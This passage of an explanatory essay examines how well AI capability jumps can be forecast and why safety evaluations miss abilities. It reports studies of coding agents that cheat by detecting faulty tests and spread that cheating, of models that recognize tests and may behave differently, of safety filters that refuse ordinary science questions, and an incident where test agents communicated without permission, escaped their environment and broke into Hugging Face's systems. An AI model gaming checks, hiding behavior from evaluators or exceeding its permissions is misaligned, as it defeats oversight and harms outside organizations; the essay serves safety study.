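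The ability appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, depending on the run. The previous-token head crossed the alarm level a median of 975 steps earlier, and the runs crossed it in almost the same order as they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). An alarm based on training loss, which measures how badly a network predicts its training data, ranked the runs just as well. But its median lead time was 50 steps, so it detected the change more than it forecast it.

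Howe then fixed the forecasting rule and tried it on runs with new settings. The third blind test used a revised rule.

| Test | Ability appeared within the forecast interval | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original settings, seeds not used for calibration | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Blind test with a wider network and less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Blind test with a new language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
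| Blind test with a new learning rate | 5 of 5 | None |

Howe revised the rule because the fixed lead of 975 steps had proved unreliable. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes at each step, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability. The ratio of the alarm step to the step at which the ability appeared was more consistent, with a median of 84 percent across 80 runs. At that ratio, an alarm at step 5,000 means the ability should appear at about step 5,950, and the interval used in the last blind test would run from 5,550 to 6,800.

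Howe also designed a language to defeat the indicator. In this language the previous-token head is useful in its own right, so it forms even in networks that can never copy. The indicator gave a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. An alarm that also required early signs of copying in the network's behavior gave no false alarms in these runs, and its median lead time was 1,900 steps. This combined alarm gave no false alarms in any of the 33 blocked runs, but with so few runs, that result is still compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 9 percent.

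The study is strong evidence that a jump in a neural network's ability can be predicted in individual training runs, and its tests for false alarms are stricter than most in ecology. It is unclear how far this result applies to the most advanced models. In published checkpoints of three families of language models with up to about a billion parameters, the previous-token head formed before the ability, but those checkpoints can't be used to test forecasts of individual runs. Nobody knows the precursor of an ability such as breaking into a well-defended computer network, and there may not be a single one. A company also trains its largest model only once, so it doesn't have 30 runs for calibrating a forecast or blocked runs that would reveal false alarms.

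Warning signals can also fail when training methods change. In Howe's experiments on grokking, an alarm that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps of warning under the original method, but none after an intervention changed how the networks learned. A general probe that needed no knowledge of the task at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed on new runs. Ecologists had the same problem with generic signals in lakes, and in both fields the indicator that worked was based on a known mechanism.

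In the original 30 networks, the gradual improvement in copying before the jump did not help predict when the jump would come. This result is uncomfortable for developers because most tests in safety frameworks measure this kind of behavior rather than what happens inside the network.

### Gains after training

Even a perfect forecast of the main training run would miss later gains in capability. Suppose the model with a success rate of 0.80 per step gets a tool that checks its work and lets it correct half of its mistakes. Its success rate per step rises to 0.90, and it finishes 35 percent of ten-step tasks instead of 11 percent, with no change to the network.

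The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. These include refining a model for particular tasks and giving it more computing power to work out an answer. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they reply, combine both.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and, less than four weeks later, released R1, a reasoning model made by training V3's base model further. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, scores V3 at 133 and R1 at 140. Models without reasoning training were improving by about 6 points a year, so a 7-point gain would have taken them more than a year. OpenAI had released the first reasoning models only four months before R1. A new technique can therefore raise the abilities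 of several companies' models within months, including models that have already passed their safety tests.

This is a problem for one of the newest proposals for an industry-wide alarm level. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for tracking pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. Companies would agree on limits based partly on loss, and would not cross one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss is attractive as an indicator because it is continuous, which avoids the problems of pass-or-fail scoring, and because it falls as abilities grow. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems once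 loss had reached about 0.76.

In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems by rewarding good results. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own capability index. Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. In oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), o3 has a worse loss than GPT-4.5 (about 0.902 against 0.876) but a much better index score (149 against 137).

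Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a limit on loss would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose 52 percent as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a 95 percent interval from 35 to 75 percent. If the same held elsewhere, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would also have more reason to work on everything else. Kaplan shares this worry and thinks heavier reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous path.

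### Cheating that spreads

All of this concerns single models, but companies increasingly use teams of agents (models that act with little supervision) that build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether cheating spreads among them.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test. For instance, if the test required 2 + 2 to equal 5, correct code would fail it. Agents were told not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could still pass by writing code that detected the test and returned the answer it required.

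When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared file of their teammates' submitted code, in which an automatic check had labeled each submission accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

However, agents in teams also cheated when they had no cheat to copy. A third of them did so in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. The label on a cheat also affected cheating, but rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents that saw it from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents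 that then saw them still cheated.

In the largest experiment, Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Over four rounds, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11 to 30 percent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters in the last round was 12 percent instead of 30.

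Copying does not explain all the cheating in these networks. In the first round, about 21 of the 191 other agents (11 percent) cheated, but the planted cheater had only six neighbors, so at least 15 of the 21 must have started without seeing it. Some may have reacted to honest neighbors whose code had failed, since in a separate experiment 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Cascades therefore seem to require a task on which cheating is already tempting.

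The results also depend on the model. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 was shown an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid also measured how three OpenAI models responded to the number of accepted cheats in the file.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
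| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

These are in effect measurements of the thresholds that Granovetter had to assume for his rioters. Most copies of gpt-4.1 will not be the first to break the rule but will break it after a single example, so a team of them can change its behavior very abruptly. A copy tested alone would almost always obey the rule.

This jump resembles a revolution more than any other described here, but a developer, unlike a secret police force, can run the same team again with one sentence changed and measure the thresholds before deploying anything. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during safety tests. It is unclear how well results from programming puzzles with a planted cheater apply to real workplaces, where cheating has to start without one and the temptations are different.

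### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

If jumps were common, we might expect to see them in the overall record of AI progress, and the early record does contain one. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, about 13 points above the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered that June. No model beat GPT-4 until almost a year later, when Claude 3 Opus scored 0.3 points higher.

Since September 2024 the best score has risen in a nearly straight line, by 14 points a year. From the release of o1 that December to June 2026, no new record exceeded the previous one by more than 3.2 points, or about 12 weeks of progress at that rate. Each score is uncertain by about the same amount, so the index could not reveal a smaller jump.

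Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up with reasoning models on three of the four measures it examined. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and checked how well each curve predicted later results. For those three measures, the best description was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The other three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

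Even in hindsight, the date of the acceleration is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI estimated that its index began accelerating in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and that another measure began accelerating in October 2024. A developer that had set its testing schedule by the old trend would have been testing too rarely for some time before the data showed the acceleration.

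That other measure comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models. It tracks the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, this length doubled smoothly about every seven months. METR (2026) warns that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the uncertainty range was 2.3 times the estimate, and METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. The trend may also bend again. According to Globaia, METR assessed research at Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

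A smooth trend in task length says something about how abrupt compounding can be. If a model makes mistakes at a constant rate, its chance of finishing a task is

0.5^(task length / length it can complete half the time)

A model succeeds 6 percent of the time on a task four times as long as those it completes half the time. If the length it can complete half the time doubles every seven months, its success rate on the same task rises to 22 percent after six months and 43 percent after a year, so a developer who tests twice a year would see the increase coming.

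Other abilities rise much faster. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts its index into an expected score:

score = 1/(1 + exp(−a × (index − b)))

Here b is the index at which a model scores 50 percent, and a is the steepness of the curve. The score climbs from 10 to 90 percent while the index rises by 4.4/a points. If the index rises 14 points a year, that climb takes about three years when a is 0.1, but about seven and a half months when a is 0.5. In the second case, tests six months apart could give scores of 3, 50 and 97 percent, even though the index rose at a constant rate.

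Such rapid rises do occur. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models had gone in six months from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 percent of games at the basic difficulty. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) described a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. The spike is weaker evidence of a jump in ability, because the number of disclosures also depends on when people get access to a model and what they use it for.

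A single score for overall capability can also hide large differences between fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives that model 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. The gap between the two fields equals about five months of progress at the current rate. A high score also does not guarantee success at ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave the two models with the highest index scores real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and neither met the standard for an employee.

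Steady growth in the index is therefore good evidence against sudden jumps in all abilities at once, but a tripwire is meant to detect one dangerous ability. To forecast that ability from the index, a developer would need to know how steep its curve is and at what index value it starts to rise sharply. The developer can estimate both from weaker models only if those models score measurably above zero, which is another reason to grade the separate steps of a dangerous task as well as the result.

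## Why a test can miss a capability that is already there

Even if a dangerous ability grows slowly enough for regular testing, the tests still have to detect it. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

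Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model could really help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that every model with this ability would pass a quiz. If only 10 percent of models without the ability also pass, a pass raises the estimate from 20 to 71 percent. If 90 percent of them pass, it rises only to 22 percent. Failing the quiz would rule the ability out, but the models no longer fail it.

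### Eight weeks in a laboratory

To get better evidence, Anthropic supported a long trial in a physical laboratory. It did not name the trial, but the description fits one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and split them at random into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the biosecurity filters switched off.

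For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone for four hours a day on harmless tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main question was how many would complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody told them which methods or materials to use, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

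While the trial was running, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict its result (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Completed all three tasks with the internet only | With the internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
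| Median of all forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. After seeing the result, they lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

But nine successes are too few to show that the models were useless. The 95 percent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The partial results favor AI. In the cell task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Pooling the tasks gives an estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from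 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably helped novices a little, and a large effect is unlikely.

Tests on a computer gave a different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments relying on this barrier can create a false sense of security. The laboratory trial partly supports both views. More than half of the novices without AI kept human cells growing, which experts had expected to be hard without a teacher, but few people in either group completed the other two core tasks.

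### A score is a lower bound

The trial measured what the models could do when used by these particular people. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. More skillful users might have gained more, but heavier use alone would probably not have been enough, since the heaviest users were no more successful at growing cells.

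Elicitation is evaluators' term for the effort to bring out a model's best performance. If a model scores 40 points with one set of instructions and tools, its ability is at least 40. Running the same test 1,000 times would make that figure more precise, but would not show that better tools could raise it to 70. Someone who treats 40 as an estimate of the model's ability would wrongly conclude that the model is below a threshold of 60.

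Further training can also bring out capabilities, as it did when DeepSeek turned V3's base model into R1. A test of V3 as released would not have shown those capabilities. Anthropic removed some biology-related data from its models' training, but acknowledges that a sophisticated attacker with a stolen copy of a model might be able to undo the effect by training it further. In that case, Anthropic's tests would have measured a weaker model than the one the attacker was using.

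A low score is inconclusive if elicitation was weak, and so is a high score if the test was unrealistically easy. When a company has both problems, hardly any result can settle the question. Even a more realistic trial can produce a result close to the threshold. In one such trial, Anthropic gave participants two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent, give or take 13 points, and those with only the internet scored 25 percent. The ratio of 2.53 was just below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, which corresponds to a score of 70 percent, well within the margin of error. Every plan also contained critical mistakes.

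### Perfect scores, missing threats and late results

A test is saturated when models already score so high that it can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, so a model much better at hacking could not have scored higher. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model scored 42.4 percent on another test, ExploitGym, so that test can still measure improvement. Epoch AI found that all the biological risk benchmarks with publicly described methods had rapidly saturated, and that it was hard to say what this meant for the actual risk.

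Saturation can hide a lot of progress. On Epoch AI's S-shaped curve with a steepness of 0.5, a model 10 points above the halfway mark scores 99.3 percent, and a model 20 points above scores 99.995 percent. That 10-point difference is more than eight months of progress at the current rate, but on a 100-question test, each model would usually miss at most one question.

Harder tests can still give a clear answer. For its higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to use Claude Opus 4.6 to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. An average of at least 1.8 critical failures would count as evidence against the capability, and the experts averaged 5.6.

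A test can also measure its subject well and still miss a danger, because it covers only threats that somebody has thought of. In February 2026, Anthropic had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most for creating a new weapon, so its scores gave only a general indication of the risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents combined with specialized biological tools may have abilities that are not apparent when evaluators test each alone. Testing an agent with each of 20 such tools separately takes 20 tests, but testing every pair would take another 190, and every group of three another 1,140. Nobody can measure how many dangers the tests leave out, because that would require a complete list of dangers to compare them against.

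Results can also arrive too late. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), says companies typically have a few days to a few weeks to test a finished model before its planned release. Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The team published the results in February 2026, almost eight months after the trial began. At the current rate of progress, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by about nine points in that time.

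The METR post proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quick tests are measuring the right thing. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the post's estimate for one leading biology benchmark, but it took a team of four more than a year. If a trial started every six months and each took eight months from start to publication, the latest published result would always describe models that were current eight to 14 months earlier. A company can tolerate this delay if it runs the model on its own servers and can tighten the safeguards later, but it cannot tighten them on a model that people have already downloaded.

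### Models that recognize a test

These problems can arise even when a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, who warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often models mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested for deception and sabotage, while OpenAI simulated ordinary coding work by its staff.

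| Model | Setting | Share of runs that mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, same reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | 9.6% |

Apollo found little misbehavior, but it did not consider this substantial evidence about whether the model was well behaved, given these rates and a testing period of only three days. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2025 with Claude Haiku 4.5. It withheld the full results of one set of tests because the model had shown many clear signs of recognizing the scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025).

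How much an evaluation misses depends on which tests the model recognizes, not only on how many. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 percent of real situations but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 41 percent of tests at random, it will break the rule in about 6 percent of all tests, so evaluators will underestimate the problem but still see it. If it recognizes every test in which it would otherwise have broken the rule, they will see no violations. This is a serious worry for tests of rare and extreme behavior, because their scenarios are probably the easiest to recognize.

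So far, recognizing a test seems to change behavior only a little. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on its behavior were modest. These measurements all come from tests of how models behave, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model would hold back in a test of what it can do.

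### Hidden opinions and hidden abilities

A model that behaves differently when tested creates the same problem as preference falsification, because in both cases the observer's presence affects what they measure.

But a developer can investigate in ways that a pollster can't, such as by looking inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal signals suggested the model suspected a test in about 29 percent of transcripts. The signals appeared in 6.8 percent of individual turns, but the model also said it suspected a test in only 0.3 percent of turns. Counting only what the model wrote would therefore have missed about 22 of every 23 cases. The method is new, though, and another 9.4 percent of turns were unclear.

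A developer can also rerun the same situation with a different model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks and found 53 percent fewer serious violations with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. When it excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57 percent. Those tasks therefore do not explain the improvement, although it could still come from a model recognizing a test without saying so.

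A developer can also give copies of the model to several teams, or train one copy on a harmless version of a dangerous task to see how quickly it learns. A government, by contrast, can't rerun last year's elections with a free press to find out what its citizens really think. But these tests on copies take time, and Apollo had three days.

Hidden abilities also come to light differently from hidden opposition. Opposition can emerge in a cascade because many citizens wait for others to speak first. An ability that testers failed to elicit can emerge when a single user finds the right instructions, regardless of what other models do. Other users can then copy those instructions.

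### Acting when nobody can rule it out

Developers have responded by adding safeguards when they cannot rule out a dangerous capability, rather than waiting for proof of it. Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced models would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year for the same reason.

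As with any uncertain warning, whether to act depends on the stakes. At the 22 percent probability in the quiz example, safeguards are worthwhile if the loss they would prevent is more than about 4.6 times their cost.

Much of the burden of safety filters falls on people with no intention of building a weapon. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 handed about 8 percent of the tasks in one general index to a weaker model, mostly in response to science questions. In another company's tests, it refused almost every question on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic manually checks some users and exempts them from its biology filters, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. It had not extended the filters to every use that might contribute to a new kind of weapon, and feared that doing so could seriously slow useful research.

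The rule is harder to follow when the safeguards are expensive. Anthropic could afford its first safeguards, but it cites a report by the research organization RAND that describes protection against the most capable states as "currently not possible". If the required response were to halt development, a company following the rule would have to stop after an ambiguous test. It would then have a strong incentive to decide that it can rule out the danger, and outsiders may disagree. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to unpublished material and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion.

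The rule also means that a tripwire sets off an alarm when the company can no longer show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, rather than when the model is found to have it. The alarm now depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model, so a company could set it off because its tests have saturated, or turn it off by finding a harder test that the model fails.

This makes the alarm less persuasive to others. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help convince governments and competitors to act, but acknowledges that its uncertainty makes the case weak. The rule also gives a company less reason to keep measuring. Anthropic now reserves its expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the stronger safeguards, so it did not repeat the two-day planning trial with Claude Opus 4.6. It could say only that its most capable models "potentially" met the threshold.

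When a company does not know how dangerous its model is, more depends on whether the safeguards are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where Anthropic collects human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to the models there.

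## What happened when AI models reached the thresholds

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it had not used for any earlier model. Its policy at the time required these safeguards if a model had reached the relevant capability threshold, or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic applied ASL-3 without having determined whether Opus 4 needed it.

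The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but the company expected a later one might. Some safeguards were filters against extended help with weapons, and others protected the model from theft. For example, Anthropic began to limit how fast data can leave the computers that store its models. If a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes and no more than 10 gigabytes can leave per hour, stealing it takes at least 100 hours, which gives staff time to notice.

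The decision also had fairly small drawbacks and was easy to reverse. Anthropic expected moderate computing costs and some blocked legitimate questions, and said it might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. The tripwire therefore produced a response in time even though the test results were unclear. Coverage was incomplete because the filters were missing from the contractors' platforms, and a similar gap at OpenAI led to real damage.

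### OpenAI's warnings, by date

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Astra, which OpenAI later placed at the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, was not involved.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's other statements, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

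| Date in 2026 | Event | Time from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents communicating and using the internet without permission | About six weeks before |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation | 14 days before |
| July 5 | The security team opens an incident and removes some of the agents' access; testing later resumes | 6 days before |
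| July 9 | OpenAI publishes its assessment that GPT-5.6 Sol is at the High threshold, not Critical | 2 days before |
| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 days after |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to discover that its own models were responsible | 8–9 days after |
| August 7 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra has reached Critical | 27 days after |
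| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it has slowed training and will revise its framework | 38 days after |
| September 1 | OpenAI concludes that Astra has reached Critical | 52 days after |

OpenAI had three warnings before the break-in but still did not recognize the intrusion as its own when Hugging Face announced it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

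### The alert that staff overruled

The tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, which left ample time to stop the evaluation. Axios reports that responders traced the suspicious activity to agents communicating in an unauthorized way. On-call staff then decided that the evaluation could continue.

OpenAI has not explained why. It conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote in a blog post the same day that they "should have". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Perhaps the staff had seen so many false alarms that they no longer took alerts seriously, or perhaps they did not understand what the agents were doing. Better monitors would help in the first case, and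 better training in the second. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behavior independently, but Forlini notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The overruled alert was outside that period.

A rough calculation suggests that stopping would have been worthwhile even if most such alerts were false. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that experts estimated the cost of the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the incident at between $4 million and $15 million. Suppose stopping the evaluation for a few days would have cost $100,000. Stopping would then have been worthwhile if it had more than a 2.5 percent chance of preventing the incident, using the lower estimate and ignoring the harm to Hugging Face.

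The chance that stopping would have prevented an incident is smaller than the chance that the alert was real, because a short stop might not have been enough. The security team intervened on July 5, but by July 8 agents were again communicating and using the internet without permission. If stopping on June 27 had a one in four chance of preventing a real incident, the alert would have needed a 10 percent chance of being real to justify stopping.

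The July response was weak partly because its leaders lacked information. OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know how significant the agents' communication was, although one team had seen it in May and responders had traced it in June. Suppose the initial chance of a serious escape is 1 percent, and each of three independent signs is five times as likely if an escape is coming. Knowing of one sign should raise the estimate to about 5 percent, and knowing of all three should raise it to 56 percent. The signs at OpenAI were probably not independent, so the difference would be smaller, but dividing them among several groups still made each one easier to dismiss.

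### A monitor that depended on the estimate

OpenAI also had a more powerful kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it was not running on the evaluations that led to the break-in. OpenAI had concentrated this monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

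If a company turns on a safeguard only for models it believes are dangerous, the safeguard will be off for any dangerous model it underestimates. Suppose a company underestimates one dangerous model in ten, and its monitor misses one incident in ten. If the monitor runs on every model, 10 percent of incidents go unnoticed, but that rises to 19 percent if it runs only on models the company has rated dangerous, because every incident involving an underestimated model is missed.

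OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two days before the break-in, shows how far off an estimate can be. It placed Sol below Critical because in tests the model could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. The assessment covered the models OpenAI was releasing, not the prototype, and gave only a lower bound on what those models could do. In the incident, some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's public products allow. Agents also pooled their work, and testing one agent at a time cannot measure what hundreds can do together. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had communicated with one another, 700 of which took part in the attack.

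In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said that it had deliberately left out the safeguards it uses in its products because the evaluation was meant to measure the models' full hacking ability. This is a good reason to turn off filters that make a model refuse, but not to turn off a monitor, since reading a model's reasoning does not lower its score. OpenAI later ran a similar test with its safeguards set only to observe.

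The tests that reveal the most about a highly capable model may also be the most dangerous to run. When models score 100 percent on a benchmark, evaluators need more difficult tasks, but difficult tasks also seem to have encouraged the misbehavior. Of the 898 tasks in this evaluation, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on tasks that appeared impossible, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

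Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, makes a related criticism in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026). He says that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, although a model can gain new abilities and create new risks during a long task. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune more bluntly that keeping a close watch on agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring".

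OpenAI estimates that the reasoning monitor it was using in late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, leaving plenty of time to stop a test. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But this monitor was newer than the one OpenAI had in early July, and the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring during the investigation. Testing a monitor on a known incident also doesn't measure how often it raises false alarms. And people can overrule a correct alarm, as they did with the June alert.

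### The case that the threshold worked

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence so far that a capability threshold can slow a developer down. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on August 7, the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On August 18, it announced that it had also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. According to Forlini, OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns.

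The suspicion about Astra also turned out to be right. Because the model might have seen older software flaws during training, OpenAI tested it on 20 that had recently become public, and had experts assess it against a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI could have argued that a browser and an operating system were not "many" systems, but it chose the more cautious interpretation, even though this delayed its product.

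Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether companies take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not whether they wait for a fixed period. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom also considered the effort legitimate, but said its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to check a model's alignment. The same month, Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

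It is hard to know how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. But it had stopped some work immediately after the incident, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that a staff member said at a conference earlier in the week of August 7 that research had been deliberately slowed. In its August 18 announcement, OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra as reasons. OpenAI had just seen its models break into another business, so it was probably more willing to act on an uncertain test result than it would have been in June.

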